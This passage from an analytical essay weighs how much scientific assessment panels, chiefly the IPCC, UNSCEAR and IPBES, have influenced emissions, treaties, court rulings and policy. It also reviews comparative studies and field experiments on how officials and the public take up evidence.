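For most other countries, the evidence linking the report to their net zero targets is weaker. *The net zero wave* (2024), a study of targets that states and large companies set between 2015 and 2023, finds that their timing closely followed UN campaigns to get governments and firms to make pledges. Countries that pledged early generally had sounder targets than late adopters, whose targets may be more symbolic. Sweden had legislated for net zero in 2017, before the report. The report and the campaigns can both help explain the targets, because UN officials needed a number to campaign for and the panel had just given them one. But a panel that depends on a large diplomatic campaign to spread its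 findings deserves only part of the credit for the targets.

### The first global stocktake

Nobody seriously doubts that the panel influenced the joint decision with which governments concluded the first stocktake in Dubai in December 2023. The decision repeats the sixth report's figures for a path to 1.5°C, which are cuts in greenhouse gas emissions of 43 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2035, relative to 2019. It also calls on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems", which no earlier climate summit had done.

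Countries were supposed to respond in their next national plans, due in February 2025. 95 per cent of them missed the deadline, according to Tandon and Keating's *UNEP* (2025), an article on that year's assessment by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Of the new plans that had arrived by the end of September, only a third supported moving away from fossil fuels. None of the G20 major economies had strengthened its 2030 target. About two-thirds of countries have now submitted plans. If they carried them out in full, emissions in 2035 would be 11 to 15 per cent below those of 2025, according to UNEP's 2026 summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). UNEP's most ambitious remaining path back to 1.5°C requires a 45 per cent cut. The plans therefore fall short of the panel's figures, which governments had accepted word for word.

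### Emissions and projected warming

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil CO₂ emissions a year | just under 23 billion tonnes (1990) | 38.2 billion tonnes (2026, projected) |
| Average yearly growth in all greenhouse gas emissions | 1.7% (1990–2015) | 0.8% (since 2016) |
| CO₂ in the atmosphere | about 354 parts per million (1990) | 427.7 parts per million (2026) |
| Warming expected this century under current policies | just below 4°C (2015) | 2.8°C (2026) |

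Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, an annual account by an international research group, projects a fall of 0.4 per cent this year. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives the range as a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent, so emissions may rise instead. Part of the projected fall comes from the conflict in Iran, which has reduced oil use. The group's total including emissions from deforestation and other changes in land use rises from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

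Growth rates in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) indicate that emissions have nevertheless grown more slowly since Paris. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion. UNEP now considers warming above 1.5°C unavoidable, and its lowest remaining path peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century.

The fall in projected warming is the best news in the table but also the least reliable, because UNEP's 2025 publications give two different starting points. According to Tandon and Keating's account of the report, the policies in force when governments adopted the Paris Agreement put the world on course for just below 4°C. The press release, carried in Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, gives 3–3.5°C instead. That lower range matches what UNEP expected in 2015 if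 governments kept their pledges, so the fairer comparison for current policies is probably a fall from almost 4°C to 2.8°C.

Some of that improvement would have appeared in the projections anyway, because forecasters ten years ago overestimated growth in fossil fuels and because methods changed. New methods accounted for a third of the 0.3°C fall in expected warming between the 2024 and 2025 reports. Projections can also get worse. In 2025 UNEP expected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries carried out their plans, and a year later it expected 2.6°C. EconoTimes' *UNEP Finds Electricity Policies Cut Emissions 9% as Pledges Lag* (2026) attributes the increase partly to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and partly to revised data on past emissions.

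The 2.8°C projection assumes only the policies that governments already have, so net-zero targets hardly affect it. In the most optimistic scenario in UNEP's 2025 report, nearly every country also meets its net-zero pledge, and warming reaches 1.9°C. If governments did what they had promised, warming would therefore be roughly 0.9°C lower. Much of what the 2018 report achieved still consists of promises that governments have not carried out.

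### Cheap technology, policy and the panel's share

Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries account for much of the slowdown. The Global Carbon Project estimates that solar and wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two-thirds of this year's growth in energy demand. Half of the emissions that renewables and electric vehicles avoid are in China. Solar power is now much like the cheap substitute in the ten-state model. A country that imports oil or has dirty air can have good reasons to switch even if it does not care about the climate.

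Government policy contributed to this progress. The panel's mitigation report found that the unit costs of solar power and lithium-ion batteries each fell by about 85 per cent between 2010 and 2019, and that wind power became 55 per cent cheaper. These products get cheaper as factories make more of them, and for many years factories did so because governments paid. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, Japan subsidised rooftop panels, and China supported the manufacturers. Goksin Kavlak and colleagues estimated in 2018 that industry's own research, larger factories and learning on the job produced about 60 per cent of the fall in the cost of solar modules between 1980 and 2012. Without subsidised markets, companies would have had much less reason to do any of this.

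Several studies estimate how much climate policy as a whole has reduced emissions. The broadest recent one, *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions* (Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues, 2026), covers 3,917 policies from 43 large or wealthy economies between 2000 and 2022. It uses a regression to relate the number of policies in force to carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output, allowing for fixed differences between countries and for anything that affected all of them in the same year. Each extra policy is associated with about 0.055 per cent lower emissions per unit of output. For a country with 245 policies, about as many as China had by 2022, that comes to roughly 13 per cent.

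Arvanitopoulos and colleagues estimate that policy avoided a total of 3.1 billion tonnes of emissions across countries in 2022, about 8 per cent of what the world would otherwise have emitted from fossil fuels. Countries that adopt many climate laws may also differ from others in ways the regression misses, so the true effect could be smaller. Stechemesser et al. (2024) used a method better suited to showing cause, looking for sudden drops in emissions soon after a policy began, across about 1,500 policies in 41 countries. The 69 drops found this way add up to only 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes, according to Arvanitopoulos and colleagues. That figure is probably too low, because the method misses policies that work gradually.

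Other evidence also suggests that policy has had a moderate effect. An OECD review of 187 studies, *The effects of climate policies on emissions*, finds a median reduction of about 5 per cent a year relative to no policy. A companion paper, *What makes climate change mitigation policies work?*, finds that income, oil prices and the rule of law explain little of why some policies work better than others. The likelier reasons are how strictly governments enforce their policies and how capable their administrations are, neither of which an assessment panel can supply.

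It is hard to tell how much the panel contributed to all this. Some connections are plausible. The European Union set up its carbon market to help meet its Kyoto commitment, and the second report probably made American negotiators more willing to agree to Kyoto. Arvanitopoulos and colleagues find that policies worked better in countries with absolute emission targets, most of which use 1990 as their reference year, as Kyoto did. But Germany's support for renewable power owed a great deal to opposition to nuclear energy after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and China's support owed a great deal to industrial ambition. Scenarios in the panel's reports also repeatedly had solar power growing more slowly than it did, so governments that relied on them would have been too pessimistic about their cheapest option.

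### Findings in court

A panel without power can also supply facts to a body that has it. Courts are well suited to using these facts, because judges need an account of the science that both sides accept, and a government cannot easily dispute a summary its own delegates approved.

The Dutch campaign group Urgenda used a range from the panel's fourth report to help win a court order against its government. The 2007 report gave a range of 25 to 40 per cent for the emissions cuts that rich countries would need by 2020, relative to 1990, in scenarios with a reasonable chance of staying near 2°C. The range appeared in a box in one chapter, not in the Summary for Policymakers. At talks in Bali that December, the United States and others kept it out of the main text of the decision, which cites the relevant pages only in a footnote. Urgenda sued the Dutch government, which was aiming for a cut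 of about 20 per cent. A court in The Hague ordered a cut of at least 25 per cent in 2015, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019.

The judges held that the European Convention on Human Rights obliges the state to protect people from dangerous climate change. They took the 25 per cent figure from the panel's range and from the many UN decisions that referred to it, rather than deciding the science for themselves. The government did not dispute the panel's findings and had itself aimed for 30 per cent until 2011, but it argued that Dutch emissions, about half a per cent of the world total, were too small to matter. The Supreme Court answered that every country is responsible for its own part. The ruling is one of the few in which a body with authority has dealt directly with this excuse, which makes diffuse risks so hard to manage.

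The panel had said only what rich countries would have to do if the world wanted a certain outcome. Judges ruled that human-rights law required countries to pursue that outcome, and so ordered what the panel had stated only conditionally. Critics objected that this turned a range from a set of scenarios into a legal norm, and that elected politicians should decide such things. The objection has some force, because the range depended on assumptions about how to divide the effort between rich and poor countries, which is a question of fairness.

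The government closed a coal-fired power station in Amsterdam early and paid for further measures. Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25 per cent below 1990 levels, just enough to comply, but a mild winter and the pandemic helped, and emissions rose again in 2021. The difference between a 20 per cent cut and a 25 per cent cut is around 11 million tonnes a year, or about 0.02 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The reduction is small, but it is one of the few that anyone can connect to a particular number in an IPCC report.

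In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women argued that their government's weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heat. The European Court of Human Rights agreed in April 2024. Its judges drew on the panel's work on how heat affects older people and on the idea of a limited carbon budget, and they faulted Switzerland for never having set a national budget or an equivalent limit. The judgment binds Switzerland, but it did not order a particular percentage cut in emissions, and the court cannot set the budget itself. In June 2024, both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough, and the government took a similar view. The committee of European governments that supervises the court's judgments was not satisfied and kept the case open in 2025.

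The International Court of Justice gave its advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025, after a campaign that Pacific students started and Vanuatu's government took up. The judges met IPCC scientists before the hearings and treated the panel's reports as the best available science. They unanimously concluded that 1.5°C is the Paris Agreement's primary temperature goal, that governments are not completely free to choose what goes in their plans, and that failing to act on emissions, including through support for fossil-fuel production, can break international law. A state that suffers harm could in principle claim compensation, though it would have to show a sufficiently direct link between the breach and the damage. The panel's work on attribution could matter a great deal in showing that link. The opinion is not binding, and so far it has mostly influenced how people argue about climate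 policy. Tandon and Keating note that UNEP cited it within months when describing the pursuit of 1.5°C as a legal obligation.

A case against Shell shows a limit of this route. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered the company to cut its emissions, including those from customers burning its fuel, by 45 per cent by 2030. The figure came from the global pathways in the panel's 2018 report. An appeals court overturned the order in November 2024. It accepted that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions but found no scientific agreement on what percentage should apply to a single company. The panel had published a figure for the world and, in Urgenda's case, one for rich countries as a group, but none for individual companies, and the judges were unwilling to set one themselves.

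### Whether emissions would have been higher without the reports

Some of the panel's harshest critics are scientists who have worked for it. In a 2021 article, *The tragedy of climate change science*, Bruce Glavovic, Timothy Smith and Iain White argued that scientists had kept their side of a bargain with society and governments had not. They proposed that researchers stop producing IPCC assessments until governments act on what they already know. Glavovic was a coordinating lead author of the sixth cycle's impacts report at the time. The emissions record supports the critics, as do the plans that followed Dubai. More certainty about the cause of warming did not produce proportionate action, and ministers can use another report to appear to be acting.

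Defenders of the IPCC point to slower growth in emissions, the fall in expected warming and the spread of net-zero targets. Allen et al. (2022) call those targets an example of "effective translation of novel scientific findings" into policy, with the IPCC as broker. Myles Allen, the first author, helped lead a chapter of the IPCC's 2018 report, so he has a stake in how its influence is judged, but he was also well placed to see what negotiators did with the report.

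The two sides agree on most of the facts. Critics compare the world with what governments said they would achieve, while defenders compare it with a world that never had the reports. By the critics' standard, the reports have clearly been insufficient. Rising emissions don't refute the defenders, because emissions might have risen faster without the reports. Slower growth in emissions doesn't prove them right either, because solar power became cheap, China's economy grew more slowly, and many other things changed at the same time.

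Settling the matter requires knowing what happens when governments do not get the reports, and nobody has produced a credible estimate for the IPCC. The main obstacle is that all governments receive the same report on the same day, so there is no comparison group. A regression like the one by Arvanitopoulos and colleagues cannot help, because it removes any effect common to all countries in a given year, including that of an IPCC report. Their counterfactual is also a world without climate policies rather than one without IPCC reports. They tried to test whether independent national advisory bodies reduce emissions, but too few countries had had one for long enough.

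A proper comparison would also have to specify what would replace the panel. Without it, scientists would still have studied the climate, and national academies and campaign groups would have published their own summaries. Rival summaries of that kind slowed agreement on ozone before 1986. The relevant comparison is therefore probably between one authoritative report and several competing ones, a much smaller difference than between knowledge and ignorance. The estimate would then have to trace how that difference affected laws and how those laws affected emissions, accounting for what each government would have done anyway.

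The reports could easily have had an important effect on emissions that is too small to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that they account for a tenth of the effect of climate policy. If policy avoided an estimated 3.1 billion tonnes of emissions in 2022, the reports' share would be about 310 million tonnes, roughly what Britain emits from fossil fuels in a year. That would be an excellent return on a panel whose central budget is on the order of ten million dollars a year. But it would also be less than 1 per cent of global fossil emissions, and less than half the uncertainty in this year's total.

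The dispute over the seventh cycle may provide a modest test. If the new reports come too late for the second stocktake in 2028, governments will have to work largely from old assessments, and researchers could compare the stocktake's text and the national plans that follow with those of 2023. The comparison could show whether the lack of new figures from the panel makes a difference to diplomats. It would be little use for judging the effect on emissions, with only two stocktakes to compare and the United States outside the Paris Agreement for the second.

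## Comparisons with other panels, from nuclear fallout to social progress

The IPCC has no comparison group, but scientists have written well over a hundred other assessments for governments. Comparing these assessments can show whether the ozone panels' success was typical and what circumstances it depended on, though it cannot replace an experiment.

### Two comparative studies

The best-known comparison is the Global Environmental Assessment project, a research programme based at Harvard University. Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson published its main results as a book in 2006. The researchers first expected that a report's influence would depend mostly on its content and on the ties between its authors and its users. After an initial round of case studies, they dropped that idea and came to see an assessment as a long series of interactions among scientists,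 officials and other interested people, with the report only the most visible product. They then re-examined their cases in this light, and added local ones because the first round had suggested that global findings often fail to reach local decision makers.

The most informative of the nine case studies hold something constant. Stacy VanDeveer found that assessments of acid rain gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe over time. VanDeveer attributed this mostly to the region's politics, as new governments sought to join the European Union, rather than to changes in the assessments. Frank Biermann compared audiences and found that global assessments of climate and biodiversity had far less influence in India than in rich countries, partly because so few Indian experts had taken part. Liliana Andonova examined why Polish and Bulgarian officials responded differently to studies commissioned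 by the same two outside bodies, the European Union and the World Bank. Andonova attributed the difference to how the assessors worked, from collecting data to writing the final report.

Other cases fit these explanations less well. Noelle Eckley Selin studied assessments of persistent organic pollutants, long-lived chemicals such as DDT. The assessments dealt with Europe and North America but strongly influenced negotiations on a global treaty, so countries do not always ignore science done elsewhere. Wendy Torrance asked why a climate assessment written at Villach, Austria, in 1985 put the subject on the international agenda when earlier ones had failed. Part of the answer was its new content. The scientists at Villach counted greenhouse gases besides carbon dioxide and concluded that serious warming could arrive decades sooner. Torrance also gave weight to the political context.

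In at least two of the nine cases, much of the influence came from circumstances that no assessor controls. The book's advice to practitioners is nearly all about things they do control, such as involving users early and writing for several audiences. That is reasonable in a guide, but it could leave readers thinking that good design matters more than the cases show. The researchers also found, more tentatively and from only one or two cases, that an assessment's influence depends on how much competing information there is. The rival national reports on ozone support this finding.

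Twenty years later, Bennett and colleagues are more pessimistic. They call the 1985 ozone assessment and the treaty that followed it arguably the high point for scientific assessment. Later assessments have helped governments set goals, but countries have carried out the resulting agreements on far too small a scale. Bennett and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 20 assessments, in which the number of questions per assessment rose over time while the number of authors hardly changed. Ties to treaty bodies give an assessment legitimacy, but they also restrict the questions and solutions it can cover.

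The review proposes a variety of smaller assessments for cities, businesses, finance ministries and regions. Garry Peterson, one of the team, explains in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Beyond consensus* that "knowledge alone is not enough". The review is an informed argument by people who have worked on assessments, several of them on the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment of 2005, but it does not measure the results of the roughly 140 assessments it counts. New audiences also would not help where the benefits of restraint go mostly to others, because a mayor or a company then has no more reason than a minister to act on a report.

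### Nuclear fallout and the 1963 test ban

The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) is the closest precedent for the UN's panel on AI. The General Assembly set up UNSCEAR to study a hazard that came from a new technology and reached people everywhere.

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Radioactive ash fell on islanders and on the crew of a Japanese tuna boat, and Japanese inspectors then found contaminated fish in the markets. Scientists began calling for a UN study that could lead to international control of testing. *Political Fallout*, Higuchi's history of the controversy, describes how the United States and Britain responded by sponsoring a purely technical committee, to keep the subject of fallout separate from that of a test ban. The UN General Assembly's *Effects of atomic radiation*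 (1955) records that the Assembly created the committee without a vote on 3 December 1955. Fifteen countries sent scientists to the committee, which reported to the Assembly and had no say over weapons.

The sponsors had most of the research and expected a reassuring report, but they lost control of the report. Japanese scientists had found highly contaminated rice, and Soviet physicists and geneticists pressed the case against testing, which also suited Soviet propaganda. *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health*, a New Zealand Press Association news story of August 1958, reports that the committee concluded that ending contamination from weapons tests would benefit human health, and added that the decisions involved were outside the scope of its work. The committee had rejected a Soviet proposal to call for an immediate end to testing by ten votes to three. An Indian proposal to name tests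 as the main source of the current rise in contamination failed on a five-five tie, with the United States in favour and Britain against.

The committee also warned that even a slow rise in radiation might injure large populations before anyone could identify radiation as the cause. It therefore advised great caution, while admitting that its estimates might be too high. The difficulty of identifying a cause later held up the IPCC.

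The US State Department's *Telegram 1310 From USUN*, a secret cable from May 1958, is unusually direct evidence that the report worried a government. It was signed by Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, who had seen a draft in which the most pessimistic assumptions gave up to 120,000 major genetic defects a year if testing continued. Lodge wrote that few of the facts were new and many came from the US National Academy of Sciences, but that the UN's name would give them worldwide attention. He expected the report to "increase pressures for test suspension", and advised that if Washington was already moving towards a suspension, it should say so before publication. The cable comes close to a comparison that nobody can make for the IPCC, because a well-placed official expected much the same facts to carry more weight in an international report than in the national one where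 they had already appeared.

The report's influence on what followed is harder to judge. President Eisenhower offered to suspend tests on 22 August, twelve days after the report came out. But the Soviet Union had announced its own suspension in March, and on 21 August experts from both sides had concluded that a ban could be monitored. Testing stopped that autumn, until the Soviet Union resumed it in September 1961. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. In its preamble, quoted in a pleading published by the International Court of Justice, they expressed a wish "to put an end to the contamination of man's environment by radio-active substances".

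IAEA's *UNSCEAR*, a short history by the UN's nuclear agency, credits the committee's first two reports with laying the scientific grounds for the treaty. The agency bases its own standards on the committee's work, so it is not a neutral judge. Higuchi treats the committee as one of several causes. Fallout had become morally objectionable, partly because of the committee and partly because citizens and local scientists had found radioactive milk and wheat in their own communities. American and Soviet engineers had also learned to test underground, so their governments could stop spreading fallout and still test bombs. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 surely contributed too. The three governments had tried for years to agree on a complete ban, as the National Security Archive (2003) recounts, before they accepted a partial one.

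The treaty greatly reduced the hazard that the committee had assessed. UNSCEAR estimates that the average person's yearly dose from fallout has fallen by more than 95 per cent since its peak in 1963. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the open air, but under international pressure France stopped in 1974 and China in 1980. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested only underground. The arms race went on as before, and about three-quarters of all nuclear tests have taken place underground, where they attract less public attention.

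The effects of fallout were diffuse, in that anyone on Earth might be harmed and no victim could prove it. But three governments caused nearly all of the fallout, could detect each other's explosions from a distance, and had an alternative to testing in the atmosphere. Those conditions probably contributed more to the treaty than the committee's design did.

UNSCEAR is still at work, and its routine influence may be a better model for other panels than its famous early years. It describes its job as giving UN agencies and governments a scientific foundation for their radiation standards, and it has never regulated anyone itself. An independent commission of experts draws on its reports to recommend dose limits, and national regulators, who have relied on those reports for decades, write the limits into law.

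### Biodiversity: better assessments and missed targets

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) is modeled on the IPCC. Governments founded it in 2012 and also control its topics and summaries, partly to avoid a repeat of the 1995 Global Biodiversity Assessment, which treaty negotiators had ignored. IPBES mainly serves the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty with 196 parties that sets global targets but lets each country decide what to do about them.

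In 2010, at a meeting in Aichi, Japan, the parties adopted 20 targets for the following decade, on issues such as deforestation, pollution and protected areas. They fully met none of them, though the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Nature* (2020), a press release on the final results, counts six as partially achieved. Dialogue Earth's *World has failed on biodiversity targets* reports that, of the targets' 60 separate elements, seven were achieved, 38 showed some improvement, 13 showed no progress or a decline, and two were unknown.

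It is unfair to blame IPBES for this failure, as critics sometimes do, because the panel had little chance to prevent it. The targets were older than the panel, and its first assessments came out only in 2016. Its best-known report, in 2019, estimated that about a million species face extinction, and the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Global Biodiversity Outlook 5* drew on it to document how badly the decade had gone.

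The period since then is a fairer test. In December 2022 governments adopted a new framework with 23 targets for 2030, and its text cites the IPBES report as evidence of the need to act. By October 2026, nearly 90 per cent of the parties had set national targets, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Report Finds Growing Global Commitment to Biodiversity Goals* (2026). Countries assessed their own progress, and rated fewer than half of the national targets they assessed as on track. Many have promised to reward activities that help nature, but far fewer have promised to cut the subsidies that harm it. Xinhua's *UN report warns global biodiversity action off track, urges implementation* (2026) adds that the targets furthest behind include those on business, consumption, subsidies and finance, which need action from outside environment ministries. That fits Bennett and colleagues'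 complaint that assessments reach the wrong officials, but it fits at least as well with the simpler explanation that farmers and fishing fleets fight to keep their subsidies and environment ministers cannot overrule them.

Pollinator policy shows how a closer link to a regulator can make a difference. The first IPBES report, in 2016, covered bees and other pollinators, and a group of governments responded by forming a coalition and promising national strategies. In 2018 the European Union banned outdoor use of three insecticides that harm bees, relying on the European Food Safety Authority, which reviews pesticides under a law that allows the Union to withdraw them. The authority studied three products and their uses, a much narrower subject than the decline of pollinators, and officials had to decide how to respond to its findings.

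### Farming and social progress

The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) had a broader subject and was not tied to a treaty. The World Bank and several UN agencies sponsored it to find out how farming research and technology could reduce hunger and poverty without ruining the land. Some 400 authors worked on it for about three years, led by Robert Watson, a former chair of the IPCC. Representatives of companies, farmers and campaign groups sat on its governing body alongside governments, which should have made it unusually legitimate.

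Instead the participants split over genetically modified crops. The authors reported that yields had risen in some places and fallen in others, and they gave more attention to small farms and ecological methods than to biotechnology. Monsanto and Syngenta, two of the largest seed and pesticide companies, withdrew before the end, complaining that the drafts undervalued their technology. Nearly 60 governments approved the summary in 2008. Australia, Canada and the United States, all big agricultural exporters, did not fully endorse it.

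The agricultural assessment appeared during a world food-price crisis, so lack of public interest cannot explain its small effect on policy. Campaigners still quote it, but no organization was responsible for acting on it, and its sponsors did not repeat it. Engineers from chemical companies stayed on the ozone treaty's technology committees because limits were coming and their employers wanted to influence them. Seed companies had less to lose by leaving the agricultural assessment, since no rule depended on its conclusions. A panel that wants industry's knowledge may therefore need a regulator that could act on its findings.

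The International Panel on Social Progress applied the IPCC's model to social questions. Academics started it, with the economist Amartya Sen as honorary head, and no government commissioned or approved its report. About 300 researchers contributed to *Rethinking Society for the 21st Century*, published in three volumes in 2018, which covers inequality, democracy, work, religion, families and other topics.

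The panel faced a problem that atmospheric scientists mostly avoid. People agree on what a tonne of carbon dioxide is, but "progress" depends on what one values, and no treaty had defined it. The panel therefore devoted an early chapter to the values and principles by which to judge a society. This was honest and probably unavoidable, but it meant that the panel supplied its own criterion, which a government that disliked the conclusions could reject without addressing the evidence. A government could also ignore the report, because no official had to receive it, reply to it or use it to explain a decision. The volumes are a useful reference for scholars, but it is hard to point to a law or programme that exists because of them.

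### New panels

Governments have kept creating panels despite this record. In June 2025, in Punta del Este, Uruguay, they established an intergovernmental panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, and planned its first full session for February 2026. It is the third panel of similar form, after the IPCC and IPBES. It starts with some advantages, since several treaties already restrict particular chemicals and the one on persistent organic pollutants has a procedure for adding more. But tens of thousands of chemicals are on the market, and they have far more makers than CFCs did.

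In a September 2024 declaration, the General Assembly called for an independent panel on evidence for action against antimicrobial resistance. It asked the four international organisations responsible for human health, animal health, food and the environment to set up the panel in 2025, and they consulted governments on its design that year. The declaration also aims to reduce deaths associated with resistant bacteria by 10 per cent by 2030, so the panel has a target that governments have already accepted, but it has no treaty that could limit a country's antibiotic use.

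Inequality is the least advanced of the three subjects. In November 2025 a committee led by the economist Joseph Stiglitz, commissioned by South Africa for its G20 presidency, recommended an international panel modelled on the IPCC. Such a panel would face a narrower version of the social progress panel's difficulty, because economists can measure incomes and wealth even where people disagree about how equal they should be. All three initiatives are too recent to show whether assessment changes outcomes.

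### The cases side by side

A 1979 treaty gave governments dealing with acid rain in Europe a forum and a shared monitoring network. In 1994 they used a common computer model to negotiate a different sulphur limit for each country. Europe's sulphur emissions have fallen by about 80 per cent since 1990, partly because many old factories in the east closed.

| Case | Link to a rule-maker | Substitutes | Who causes the harm | Result |
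|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Close: the treaty requires assessments and can tighten limits | Found for most uses within years | A few chemical companies | Near-complete phase-out; ozone recovering |
| Acid rain in Europe | Close: negotiators used a shared model | Cleaner fuel, filters | Mainly large power stations and factories | Sulphur down about 80% |
| Fallout | Loose: reports to the General Assembly | Underground tests | Three governments, later five | Open-air tests ended |
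| Climate | Moderate: treaties use the reports, but countries set their own plans | Expensive until the 2010s | Almost everyone | Emissions still high, growing more slowly |
| Biodiversity | Moderate: global targets, national choice | Few for land | Farmers, fishers and builders everywhere | Targets missed |
| Farm technology | None | Disputed | Many farmers, a few large suppliers | Little visible change in policy |
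| Social progress | None | Not applicable | No identifiable group | Little visible change in policy |

In the table, a close link to a rule-maker seems to help but is not essential. The fallout committee had a loose link, but the hazard it assessed shrank sharply, while IPBES has a closer link and its targets are off track. The results match the other two columns more consistently. All three clear successes involved fairly few polluters, and those polluters had alternatives.

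Seven cases are too few to separate these influences, especially as the favourable conditions tend to occur together. The table's entries are also judgements by people who know how each case ended. A similar table drawn up in 1987, when CFC-113 seemed irreplaceable, might have put ozone among the hard cases. The availability of substitutes is partly a result of successful policy as well as a cause of it.

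The choice of cases is another problem. Clark and colleagues observed in 2006 that no full catalogue of assessments existed, and nobody has yet written a history of most of the 140 or more that researchers have counted. Researchers have little reason to open the archives of a panel that failed, because it left no treaty to explain, so published studies probably make assessment look more effective than it usually is. They can also miss quiet successes, such as the scientific committees that recommend catch limits to fisheries bodies every year. And governments may be most willing to set up a panel on a problem they already intend to tackle, in which case the panel gets credit for action they already intended to take. Researchers could test effectiveness better by picking assessments at random from the catalogue and tracing what each one's intended users did over the following decade. Neither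 the Harvard project nor the 2026 review attempted this.

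## Field experiments and statistical studies of reports and ratings

Researchers can offer findings to some mayors or members of the public and not others, and can compare states that a published rating covers with states it leaves out. These studies therefore have comparison groups, which the histories of ozone and climate lack.

### Brazilian mayors and a letter to taxpayers

Brazil has 5,570 municipalities, each with an elected mayor who controls a good deal of local policy. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with the national confederation that trains these mayors. At its convention in late 2016, they randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on collecting local taxes; the other 937 were not invited. An instructor presented trials in which reminder letters had persuaded more people to pay. In Peru, for example, a simple letter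 raised compliance by 10 per cent, and a letter adding that most people pay on time raised it by 20 per cent.

Interviewers phoned municipal officials 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which group each municipality belonged to. In the uninvited group, 31.7 per cent of those who answered said their municipality sent reminders. Attending the session raised this share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 21 points.

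Only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors attended, and they may have been more interested than the rest. Hjort and colleagues therefore compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, then scaled up the difference to allow for attendance. Their figures imply that an invitation alone raised adoption by about 4 percentage points. This smaller, unscaled estimate is probably the better guide for a panel, because it can publish a report but cannot make ministers read it.

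Tax officials' answers gave almost the same estimate as the mayors' own, so the mayors were probably not just trying to please the researchers. The session had no effect on the use of financial incentives for taxpayers, which suggests it did more than remind mayors about tax. But simply recommending that mayors send letters might have worked equally well, and a panel that follows the non-prescriptive rule is not allowed to do that.

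In a separate experiment, 764 officials estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. Many were willing to give up lottery tickets, worth about $36 on average, to see the result of a real trial. After seeing it, they moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it, though about a quarter of the officials did not change theirs at all. They were no more likely to accept results that confirmed their existing views than results that did not, but they gave too little weight to the size of a study. By a standard statistical rule, a large Colombian trial deserved 10.9 times the weight of a small Jamaican one, but officials gave it only 1.8 times. If ministers reason in the same way, a panel that combines hundreds of studies may get little more attention than a single striking study.

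### American cities and their own trials

Officials might take evidence more seriously if they had helped produce it. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. Most tested a letter or email meant to get residents to do something, such as pay a bill on time. The cities had chosen the topics, approved the wording and tested it on their own residents. On average, the new versions raised the response rate by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of 15 per cent.

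Starting in 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues asked each city department whether it was using the version it had tested. Departments had adopted the tested version after only 27 per cent of the trials.

| Type of trial | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| Result zero or negative | 25% |
| Result positive but possibly due to chance | 25% |
| Result positive and statistically significant | 30% |
| Smallest third of effects | 17% |
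| Largest third of effects | 38% |
| City's original staff member had left | 19% |
| City's original staff member still there | 33% |
| Communication was new | 12% |
| Communication already existed | 67% |

Only the last of these contrasts is too large to attribute to chance. Departments that had tested a change to a letter they already sent usually kept the change. They usually stopped sending letters that were new for the trial, including two that had raised the response by more than 20 points. Printing costs don't explain this gap, because it was just as wide for emails. It also appeared between trials in the same city, so differences in how well cities are run don't fully explain it. DellaVigna and colleagues blame inertia, since sending the old letters was already someone's job but nobody had been assigned to send the new ones.

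Evidence appears to have mattered more for communications that cities already sent. In the 21 trials of these, a small sample, cities adopted 90 per cent of the versions with statistically significant benefits and 45 per cent of the others. When the researchers asked city officials what would help them adopt successful changes, the officials ranked priority from their leaders first, and stronger evidence and simple reminders last. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the cities obtained only a third of the improvement their own trials had made available.

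The study has no comparison group of cities without trials, so the 27 per cent adoption rate does not measure how much the evidence increased adoption. Nobody randomized which letters would be new, either. But distrust, cost and political opposition are unlikely to explain the low rate, since the cities had settled those matters before each trial began. DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found signs that the session had more effect in places already sending letters, though another model fits those data about as well.

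### Telling the public what scientists agree on

Panels also hope to reach voters, who could then press their governments to act. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), researchers randomly assigned 10,527 people to read one of three short texts. The first said that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The second added that 88 per cent agree it is a crisis, and the third was a control. Before reading, participants estimated the scientific consensus at about 85 per cent on average.

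The table compares the first message with the control using Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| What the researchers measured | Effect (*d*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
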